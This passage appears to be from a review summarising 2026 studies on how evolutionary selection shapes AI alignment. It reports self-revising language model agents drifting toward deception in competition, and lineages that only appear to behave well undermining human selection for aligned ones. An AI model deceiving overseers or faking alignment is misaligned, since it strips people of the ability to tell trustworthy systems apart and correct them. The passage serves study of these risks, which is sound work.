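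Two other studies reached broadly similar conclusions. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) found that the most important factor in its simulations was how closely the visible sign of alignment correlates with a belief's real value. When that sign mattered much more for reproduction, the models' average real value fell from −0.058 to −0.083. The paper suggests review by outsiders who have no direct stake in a model's survival as a remedy. *Evolving Deception* (2026) tested language model agents that revise themselves while competing, and found that they drifted towards deception even where honest strategies could still succeed. These agents are closer to real AI systems than Harris's equations are, but the competition was still artificial.

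Rewarding AI for being useful to people may not be enough to favour alignment. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) treats aligned behaviour as reducing an AI lineage's own reproduction. If the benefits to people lead them to support all AI systems equally, the aligned lineage bears the whole reduction but gets only a share of the support, so it becomes less common, as helpers did among unrelated partners. Selection favours alignment only if people direct their support to the lineages that behave well. To do that, they have to be able to tell those lineages apart from ones that only appear to behave well, and selection for deception would undermine that ability.
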